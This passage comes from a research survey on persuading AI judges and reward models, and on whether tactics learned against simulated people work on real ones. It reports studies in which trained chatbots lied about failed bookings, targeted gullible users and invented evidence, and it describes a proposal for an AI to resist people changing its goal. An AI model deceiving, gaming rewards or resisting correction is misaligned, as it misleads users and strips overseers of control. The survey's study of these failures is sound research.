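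Persuasion raised the marks models gave by up to 8% on average. The largest rise in the detailed results was on one collection, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's average went from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most robust, but its marks still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much more resistant, and combined techniques worked better than single ones. Telling the judge to guard against persuasion helped only partly. Appeals to pity worked worst and often backfired. On all six collections, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters gave lower marks to solutions that pleaded hardship.

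An 8% rise is small compared with the scores these judges gave without any persuasion. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores ranged from 3.88 to 4.40 out of 5, though every solution was wrong. A solution with one error deserves some credit, but an agent facing this judge might gain more by submitting neat wrong answers than by trying to persuade it.

This experiment has a correct answer, which most studies of persuasion lack. But it has no human markers, so it can't show whether teachers would have fallen for the same sentences. The appeal to consistency, which suggests that the judge has approved similar work before, is the best candidate for a weakness beyond those people have. It produced the largest average rise, and the judge starts every run from the same state, so it can't check the claim against memory as a teacher could.

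Messages can also persuade judges to change verdicts they have already given. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose between two answers for each of 100 prompts. The judges changed 2 of their 200 verdicts when run again on the same input, and none when asked neutrally to reconsider. When sent a message in favour of the answer they had rejected, they reversed 49% of their verdicts. When the message cited disagreeing experts, they reversed 74%. Among the reversals for which human preferences were available, 64% moved away from the answer people had preferred.

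The researchers also tested whether the messages could steer a judge to a chosen answer, by having each message back one of the two answers regardless of which the judge had picked. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request. That works out to about 9 verdicts in 100 moving towards the favoured answer and about 11 moving away from it. The judges seem to have taken any challenge as a sign that they had been wrong, even when the message agreed with them.

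Even without steering, an agent that can talk back can gain by challenging only the verdicts that go against it, because every reversal then favors it. How often it would succeed is uncertain. In the balanced test, the message backed a rejected answer about half the time, so the 9 in 100 suggest that roughly 18% of the rejected answers it backed were then accepted, well below the 49% in the earlier test.

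Many people, like the judges, would waver on hearing that experts disagreed with them, and sometimes they would be right to. Evidence on how people respond to appeals to credibility is mixed. On ChangeMyView, these appeals were associated with success when combined with other appeals. In the conversations recorded by Moore and colleagues, and in a larger set of debates that they reanalysed, messages that relied on credibility were associated with slightly less persuasion. The judges' deference to experts may be partly humanlike, but nobody challenged the human raters in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare it with.

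### The taste for flattery

Researchers have studied reward models' weakness for flattery longer than their other weaknesses. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined five leading AI assistants and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to the summary in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they also found that human preference data measurably tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. If that is the whole explanation, reward models inherit the weakness from human raters, who like flattery, and assistants then supply it.

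Later work makes the explanation less simple. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointed out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They had a language model grade the answers in three large collections of human ratings, both for how far each answer validated the user's claim and for whether the claim deserved it. For each collection they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one:

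| Collection | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People's preference for validation is weak overall, and much of it is for validation that is deserved. But on moral and personal claims that the grader marked invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred validation, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred responses that didn't validate the claims. How much flattery a reward model learns therefore depends on whom the developers asked and how they asked.

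The most direct comparison of people with models is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), in which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as flattery, length, jargon, vagueness or a list format, and kept the rest as close to the original as they could. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general language models judged the same pairs.

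People picked the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so as often or slightly less. The general language models picked it about 75% to 85% of the time, including on many pairs where people did not, so their weakness for flattery is largely an added one. The reward models' similar rate to people's suggests that they inherited the weakness, but they often picked flattery on different pairs. Their verdicts differed from the human majority on about 41% of the flattery pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts, which had only three raters per pair, but how much is unknown.

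Other biases are easier to classify as inherited from people or added by the models. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, disagreeing on only about 15% of pairs, so if this preference is a weakness, the models inherited it. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, mostly because the models preferred the worse version and people did not, so the models added these biases.

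Developers usually cannot do this sorting from the ratings alone. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a preference label records which answer someone chose but not why. Someone who chose a warm, accurate answer over a cold, vague one may have cared only about accuracy, but a reward model trained on that choice can still learn to reward warmth.

A model can also learn flattery from a judge's instructions, without a human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for 20 admirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to favour flattery. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small model on criteria that promoted either a quality or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to promote a quality wrongly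 agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for the others. The difference is small, and 20 qualities picked at random had effects in both directions. But the effect appeared for all 20 selected qualities and grew throughout training.

Training can turn a reward model's slight preference into a strong habit in the agent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the agent's original behaviour. In the simplest version, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a rater prefers the flattering answer 55% of the time and the reward model copies that preference exactly, which would make the gap 0.2. If the agent began by giving both answers equally often, it flatters in 55% of its answers at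 β = 1, matching the rater, but in 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

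## Do tactics learned against a model work on real people?

Tactics that AI systems found by searching against models of people have often worked on real people too, in tasks ranging from simple choices to political argument. There is less evidence for today's simulated people, because several teams that trained agents against them did not test the results on real people.

### Four possible results

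Suppose an agent searches for messages that win a fixed human model's approval for something bad, and someone then shows messages to people of the kind the model represents. Each message falls into one of four cases:

| | People are won over | People are not won over |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is won over** | Inherited weakness: the model shares a human fault | Added weakness: the fault is the model's own |
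| **The model is not won over** | Missed weakness: people have a fault that the model lacks | No weakness on this message |

Because the search picks the messages, this is a harder test than a fidelity score, which usually rests on ordinary inputs.

Spot checks by a person can catch a weakness that only the model has, but not one it inherited from people. A weakness that people have and the model lacks does no harm when the model is a judge, because the agent being judged gains nothing from it, but it matters to a developer who tests messages on the model to see whether they are safe to send to people.

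A fair test needs a control, because a capable persuader may move people without having trained against any model. What counts is how much the training adds:

share carried over = gain with people / gain with the model

A share near 1 suggests that the weaknesses are inherited, and a share near 0 suggests that they are added. The experimenter also needs independent evidence that approval was a mistake. Few of the experiments below have both the control and this evidence.

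### Steering people through a frozen model

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the cleanest measurement of how much of a tactic's effect carries over from a model to people. In its experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley or sad face after each choice. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would earn a smiley. It tried to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 smileys to each square, so it could not simply assign more to the target.

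Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against the frozen network and tested it on 157 new people. The network chose the target 76.4% of the time and the people chose it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. About three-quarters of the adversary's effect on the network therefore carried over to people: (70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50). The remaining quarter may reflect weaknesses that only the network had, although the researchers point out that the two groups of people may also have differed.

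The adversary placed the target's smileys on turns when the person was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's smileys on turns when the person was unlikely to see them. Every face that people saw was accurate. The prosecutor in the courtroom does something similar with his tests, but the adversary learned its method from the frozen network alone.

The network had learned only from ordinary play, yet it predicted fairly well how people would respond to an opponent built to exploit them. This is some evidence that a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can stay accurate on manipulative ones. But the game had only two buttons, and language gives an adversary far more options.

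Even a fairly rough model can be useful to a manipulator. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who used an AI adviser to make decisions, such as whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. The adviser gave a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact about the stranger had counted. Li and Yin trained small models on the decisions of 272 people across four tasks, and these models predicted a person's decision correctly 65% to 79% of the time.

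Li and Yin then adjusted the explanations until the models predicted the intended decision, for example that men earn more than $50,000 and women less. The adjusted explanations still had to support the adviser's real recommendation. New participants who saw them made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw standard explanations, although the recommendations were the same, and they generally noticed nothing odd. When Li and Yin used the method to encourage correct decisions instead, it improved people's performance in most of the tasks.

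People and machines can also share a weakness that nobody tried to copy into the machines. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes experiments with pairs of nearly identical pictures, altered so that neural networks would classify them differently. When people were asked which picture looked more like a given thing, the alterations biased their choices too.

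### Chatbots trained on simulated users

The best-known experiment on training a chatbot against simulated people tested only whether the chatbot could exploit the simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They built four environments:

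| Environment | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | News that a booking had worked, when it had failed | To lie about the booking, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks so that more users took it |
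| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in larger chatbots from the Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In those runs, every simulated user could be exploited. For therapy talk, the researchers made most users independent-minded and only some gullible. Even when just 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. It still did this when their backgrounds did not explicitly describe them as gullible.

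The team tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The team also used a second language model to filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, and none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel, which the filter was less likely to catch.

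Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem too, because chatbots trained on exploitable users scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the users in training were gullible, the scores did not change at all.

No real people took part, so the experiment shows only that training finds a simulated user's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real users would be costly and possibly unethical, and that their results matter if even a small fraction of real people would reward harmful answers.

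Some of the weaknesses are more likely than others to be shared by real people. The booking trick works because the user cannot see whether the booking went through. Real customers can't see this either, so they would probably believe the lie until the ticket failed to arrive. The simulated therapy users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had set them up to, so the simulation doesn't show how many real people would do the same.

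### Wrong answers that people accepted

Another experiment did show the results to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model with a reward model. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could count the mistakes that people approved.

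In the reading task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other had learned general preferences from votes on Chatbot Arena.

In the programming task, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. Most people wrote only a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward was a good hand-built model of a hurried reviewer, since it correlated with individual reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

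People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

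| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the answers more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain this.

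The reading model had learned to invent statistics and quotations that readers believed, and to argue consistently for wrong answers where it had previously contradicted itself. The programming model had learned to write code so tangled that the reviewers had to rely on their tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of these tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the one written before training passed 58.3%, but only the one written before training failed the reviewer's first test.

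Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based directly on whether the answers were correct. Those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which links the effect to the flawed reward and not to training in general.

On the face of it, the people shared the weakness of the reward, which makes this the inherited case.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code for the reading task and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the language model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it had no way to check whether the language model was right. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter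 about 98% of the time whatever the question.

They repaired the setup for the general reward model by giving both models the full story and switching to a newer language model that could read it. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put back the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study or test the other two settings. Micah Carroll worked on both this critique and the experiment with simulated users, which had cited Wen's user study as supporting evidence from real people.

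Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics objected that the paper mentions neither choice, although it presents the setup as standard practice.

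An agent can learn to fool people from a judge that knows less than they do. In the experiment, the reward model judged arguments without the story, and the arguments it scored highly also fooled people who had the story in front of them. The critics are probably right, though, that the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF when both models have the information they need.

The repaired run also illustrates a condition in the original argument, that an agent gains from making a bad outcome look good only if this scores better than an honest alternative. Once the language model could read the story, it could answer correctly, and it learned to do so in training. This suggests that giving both the agent and the judge better information is a promising defence when the agent can find the right answer. On problems too hard for the agent, the incentive to mislead would return.

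The programming result holds up better. The software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. The human reviewers really did rely on a few simple tests, and the reward was designed to copy this weakness.

### Choosing replies with a predictor of persuasion

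The largest test on real people came a year later and concerned politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked with language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation.

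In one part of the study, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn, a persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same best-of-N selection that can go wrong with a faulty reward model. The predictor was a fixed model of how people respond to persuasion, and the chosen replies were tested on new people.

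With open models, replies selected by the predictor moved opinion 2.32 percentage points further than unselected ones. Selection raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So at least part of what the predictor had learned was true of people.

The average gain was only 0.63 points with models that their developers had already trained extensively, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and there was no gain in one of the two experiments. The researchers suggest that such models write more uniform replies, which leaves the predictor less to choose from. More varied replies could bring a larger gain, and the researchers note that their predictor chose only among replies to the same instructions.

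Selection also made the open models less truthful. The share of their factual claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 points. But the falsehoods don't seem to have made them more persuasive. When the team told the largest open model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but its persuasiveness did not significantly change. Replies with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive and to contain more errors.

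Extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion. The selected replies added 1.15 claims per conversation, and when the researchers compared different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The predictor apparently also detected other features that persuade people.

Giving the models, including a version of the predictor, personal details about each participant added less than one point. An agent may therefore not need a separate model of each person to find what works on people in general.

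The experiment has the control needed to test whether tactics carry over from a model to people. The result shows that a frozen model can have learned enough about what persuades people for a search to find tactics that work on them. It doesn't show how often the search would lead people to approve something bad, because the issues were matters of political opinion, with no independent check on which positions were bad.

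The persuaders in these experiments are now old. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) beat champion debaters with newer ones that used no predictor. These persuaders were only told to argue with plenty of facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. It is not yet known how much more a persuader that strong could gain by searching against a model of its audience.

### Training against simulated people in 2026

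Researchers have since trained persuaders directly against language models that play people. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used the Old Bailey trial records in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror, which rated how likely it was to convict after each of three turns. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence for each case, so the team could count any evidence it made up. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief.

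When a juror started out only 10% inclined to convict, training raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also became more insistent, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. The best compromise the team found combined advice on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

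It is uncertain how much of this would work on a human jury. Invented testimony would probably persuade jurors who couldn't check it. Insistence might not, and it resembles the bare repetition that swayed the plain simulator in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. The inventions also became easier to detect as training went on. When the researchers had the same version of the prosecutor assess invented claims from different stages, it recognised the later ones more often. Yet the simulated juror kept being persuaded, which suggests that human jurors might not share all of its gullibility. Showing them the same speeches, along with the evidence list, would help to settle this.

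A tactic's success against several simulators is weak evidence that it will work on people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuader trained against one simulated listener also worked on other language models in that role. This might reflect something general about persuasion, but the models' agreement with one another on ChangeMyView suggests that a tactic could also work on several models by exploiting a fault that they share and people lack.

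A study of emergency warnings compared simulated listeners directly with people. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, built an AI operator that tries to persuade reluctant residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. Using recorded conversations, they trained a system that chooses which style of persuasion to use at each turn. They compared it with a plain language model and with a model that could look up examples from the recordings. Each operator talked to nine characters, played first by a language model and then by people:

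| Operator | Success with simulated residents | Success with people playing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 81% | 74% |
| Language model with examples | 78% | 68% |
| Trained choice of style | 63% | 79% |
| All three together | 74% | 74% |

The overall success rate was the same with simulated residents as with people, but the operator that came last with simulated residents came first with people. A developer who relied on the simulation would have discarded that operator. One character, Mary, agreed to leave in none of her three simulated conversations with the trained operator, but in seven of eight when a person played her.

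The trained operator succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations with people and the plain model in 42, and with so few conversations the difference could easily be chance. The people were also playing a role, and someone whose own house is at risk may be harder to persuade. Zhang and colleagues list the simulator's inaccuracy as only one possible reason for the poor simulated result, along with weaknesses in their own method. Still, the study shows why it is not enough for a simulator to match people on average. An agent trained on a simulator learns from differences between tactics, and the simulator can get those wrong even when its average is right.

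Some models of people also miss weaknesses that real people have. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, on a game in which a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals and the target knows only part, so the persuader can win by revealing the right facts and withholding the others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values, so rhetoric had no effect on it.

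o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who first played assigned roles and later acted on their own opinions. Against people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the target knew and valued. If o3 had been tested only on the program, with its knowledge and values hidden, it would have looked like a poor persuader, because the program lacked the human openness to rhetoric that o3 seems to have used.

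## Can a model keep a person's judgement without the persuadability?

A model can only partly keep a person's judgement without the persuadability, because developers would need to know which of the person's responses are errors. If they copy every response, the model inherits the person's weaknesses, and if they correct some, the model is only as good as their theory of what counts as an error.

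Some responses are easy to identify as mistakes. When people saw two separate decisions, most chose a pair of bets that is $10 worse than another pair on offer, whatever happens. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is still wrong when its author pleads hardship. A judge trained to ignore the framing and the plea in such cases loses nothing. It is harder to tell when someone hears an argument about which future is better and changes their mind. The argument may have fooled them or taught them something, and a faithful model changes its verdict in both cases.

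### Telling manipulation from information

A filter that removed manipulation before the model saw it would solve the problem, but it would need a definition of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common one, in which manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It also notes that researchers disagree about how to make this distinction in practice.

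Some definitions of manipulation depend on the sender's aim. Shen and colleagues treat manipulation as covert pursuit of an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. This covers a chatbot that secretly steers people toward a product. But a filter that is given only the sentence can't apply the definition, because a friend and a salesman on commission can send the same sentence. The definition also excludes an agent that merely searches for high scores, since its developers gave it that aim openly.

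Other definitions consider how the message influences people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives the example of emotional framing, which can sway a judgement through cues other than the merits of the argument. This is a weakness in people's judgement, but emotion is sometimes relevant to the merits. A complete description of a famine, for example, would probably upset some readers. To apply this definition, the filter would need a measure of how much emotion each subject warrants.

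*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a test that a simulated person could apply. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. It is hard to decide whose scrutiny should count. The prosecutor's evidence withstands the scrutiny of a judge who reasons perfectly, yet she convicts 30 innocent people in every 100 defendants. If the test instead uses a wiser version of the person, developers would already need the improved model they are trying to build.

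In 2018 Wei Dai argued that this difficulty gives attackers a lasting advantage. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted a belief, so an attacking AI has a clear measure of success to optimise. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and discussion, and nobody knows how to measure that. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but Dai thought it would badly harm a person's moral development. He also thought that harm could occur without an attacker. An AI trying to help someone discover what they most want could end up searching for inputs on which their values misfire, and might produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments.

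Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so a person with an equally capable AI on their side should be able to cope. He considered an attacker whose AI drafts several things a person might naturally say in conversation, then sends whichever pushes the listener furthest toward some conclusion, X. The listener's AI can predict that effect too, so after a few such messages it should notice that the errors keep pointing toward X.

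As an invented example, suppose natural remarks move the listener toward X or away from it by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who always sends the best of ten drafts moves the listener about 1.5 each time, or 15 after ten messages. An honest conversation of the same length would typically drift about 3 either way, so the attack stands out. But if X is true, honest remarks might also average 1.5 toward X, and the two conversations would look alike. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem. The defender never sees the drafts the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to tell whether someone selected the messages or sound discussion leads to X.

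Dai imagined a filter that learns what an uncompromised person might naturally say and flags anything unusual. He objected that people who honestly reached an unexpected conclusion would then look like victims of an attack. Moral progress would depend on what the filters had been built to expect. A fixed human model already locks in the judge's starting preferences, and such a filter would add a second kind of reward lock-in by also fixing which arguments the judge may hear.

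### What a judge loses by refusing to budge

Developers could avoid much of this by making the judge stubborn, but a judge that never changes its mind can't learn from good arguments. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) measured this trade-off in language models that answered factual questions. Training Llama 3.1 70B only to resist bad persuasion cut the rate at which it adopted misinformation by about 46 percentage points. When it was also trained to accept good persuasion, the drop was slightly smaller, at about 38 points.

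Another test shows the downside of the extra resistance. In half of its examples, someone tries to talk the model out of a correct answer, and in the other half out of an incorrect one. A model that never changes its answer scores 50%, and so does one that always gives way. To score higher, a model has to tell good reasons from bad ones. Balanced training gave the model high accuracy and still kept it from abandoning its answers when a user merely asked whether it was sure.

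This is encouraging for subjects with known answers, where the trainers could see which changes of mind were improvements. A judgement about a whole future, or about which of two lives a person would rather lead, has no known answer to check against.

### Simulated people who choose what they experience

One could improve the conditions in which a person judges instead of correcting the person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an early attempt at this. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano defined the machine's goal as the output of a program that would take an extremely long time to run, in which hypothetical people work out what the goal should be. He claimed only that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that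 did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

Dai later described such an idealised person more concretely, as a simulated human brain in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company. Nobody outside can reach them to flatter or frighten them. If they work out their values without seeing the agent's proposals, the agent can't sway their deliberation by how it presents those proposals, and it has to apply their conclusions to its plans afterwards.

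Shah objected that he would often trust real people in the relevant circumstances more than idealised people reasoning about those circumstances from afar. The objection has merit, because someone who has never been seriously ill may judge a hospital badly, however long they think about it in comfort.

Christiano replied that this applies only to some kinds of idealisation. If a person thinks an experience would improve their views, the idealised version can choose to have it. The purpose is to give them the experiences they consider best for reaching correct views, without the limits that technology and competition place on real people. Shah accepted that he had misunderstood the purpose, but he still wondered about unpleasant experiences. An idealised person might refuse to undergo waterboarding, even though knowing what it is like matters for deciding what may happen to others. Dai answered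 that they could choose even this once they had found a safe way to do it, and that the important difference was that nobody would force them to face strange inputs before they were ready. Shah withdrew his statement about trusting real people more. He had also hoped that developers could train the real people who supervise AI not to have these weaknesses, and Dai questioned how anyone would do that.

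Control over the pace should help a judge resist persuasion, because someone who can stop, sleep, consult a friend and come back next month is harder to rush than someone who must give a score within the hour. But this protection depends on the person's choices. A simulated Bob who may read whatever he likes might decide to watch conspiracy videos, and nothing in the setup would mark this as a mistake. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that idealised people have the same vulnerabilities as real ones and behave better only because of their environment. Because they are inaccurate predictions of real people, they may also judge worse than the originals, or stay sane for only an hour of simulated time.

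Dai still had several doubts about the idealised judges. They might favour their simulated selves over the real people they stand for. They might also behave differently if they worked out that they were in a simulation, a concern that Christiano credited to Vladimir Slepnev. Dai also suspected that careful reasoning, even with plenty of time and friendly company, might lead only a small fraction of people to correct judgements, since some arguments may be extremely persuasive but wrong. He wanted researchers to study what good philosophical reasoning consists of and build that into an AI directly, which would supply the missing theory of error. Shah doubted that an AI could outdo thousands of years of human effort at this on the first try without human feedback.

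Isolation may not last either. In a discussion of a similar design, one participant noted that simulated researchers might understand the situation well enough to start modelling the AI that will act on their answer. They could do this for a good reason, to check what the AI would do with each possible goal. But modelling the AI in detail would expose them to its influence again.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a group that includes Christiano, outlines a different route. Each person judges only what will happen to them over the next 24 hours, then picks someone to take on the larger question, by default a slightly later version of themselves. That person does the same, and after many steps the delegates have learned enough to judge the distant future, so nobody has to evaluate something far beyond their understanding. Christiano wanted these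 people to resemble the ones who will really exist as closely as possible, so that none of them would conclude that they existed only to answer the question.

He admitted that this version also has a flaw. A wiser delegate who realises that something went wrong earlier in their own history may have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could lead the AI to choose a different history in which that delegate never exists. The delegates can therefore have a stake in the verdict they are asked to give.

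All of these designs are far beyond what anyone can run, which is why Dai considered direct simulation impractical. As a compromise, he proposed an AI whose final goal refers to the idealised people but which learns from real people in the meantime. If the real people became corrupted, the AI could stop relying on them once it was powerful enough to work out the goal for itself. Dai added that it should resist attempts by real people to change that goal. This would guard against a corrupted public, but it would also protect any mistake in the idealisation from correction. In a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, someone working on ARC's method proposes more modestly that AI should give people time, space and safety to work out what they want, while keeping options open, and should not replace their deliberation.

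### Taking the description away from the agent

Idealised people still need to learn what a plan would do, and ARC's scheme assumes an AI that answers such questions truthfully. Giving the modelled person truthful information is also a repair in its own right. Developers could have a separate program describe each outcome by fixed rules, or let the modelled person explore the outcome freely instead of following a display that the agent controls.

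If a describer writes exactly one description of each plan, the agent has less room to manipulate the model through presentation, because it gains nothing by trying 1,000 wordings of a bad plan. There may be no neutral way to say that 200 people live and 400 die, so the wording will still favour some kinds of plan over others. But the agent can no longer choose the slant separately for each plan.

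The agent can still choose the plan. Google DeepMind researcher Dragan (2024) gives an example in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees that they have a table and gives a thumbs up. A neutral describer that reports the state of the user's booking would also report that they have a table, and it would be accurate. To prevent the error, the describer would have to treat the person who lost their table as relevant, which requires some understanding of what the user cares about.

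ARC's report makes the same point about predicted futures that people judge by video. Some "look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad".

Suppose the agent has 1,000 bad plans, each with five serious faults, and an impartial inspector finds any given fault half the time. The chance of missing all five is 1 in 32, so about 31 of the plans will appear to have no faults. If the inspector is a fixed program whose behaviour the agent can predict, the agent submits one of those 31. Developers can prevent this by waiting until the agent has submitted its plan and then choosing at random what the inspector checks. Any plan with five such faults then has only about a 3% chance of passing. But the agent can switch to a plan with one fault of a kind that the inspector, though still impartial, finds only one time in 100, and this plan passes 99% of the time.

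Letting the person explore freely has the same limit. They look where they expect trouble, so the highest-scoring outcomes include some whose problems are elsewhere. Armstrong's marketing worlds score well this way, without anyone directing the person's attention.

A describer that reported everything relevant, including what nobody thought to ask, would largely solve this. But Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why training one is hard. Trainers reward the describer for right answers to questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, a describer that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that tells the trainers what they already believe, so training doesn't favour the truthful one. If the trainers make mistakes, the second describer scores better. The two differ on questions the trainers can't check, which is where they need the describer.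 ARC calls getting an AI to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". If a describer learned to say what people believe, the agent would face the person's weaknesses again through the describer.

### Asking the same person several ways

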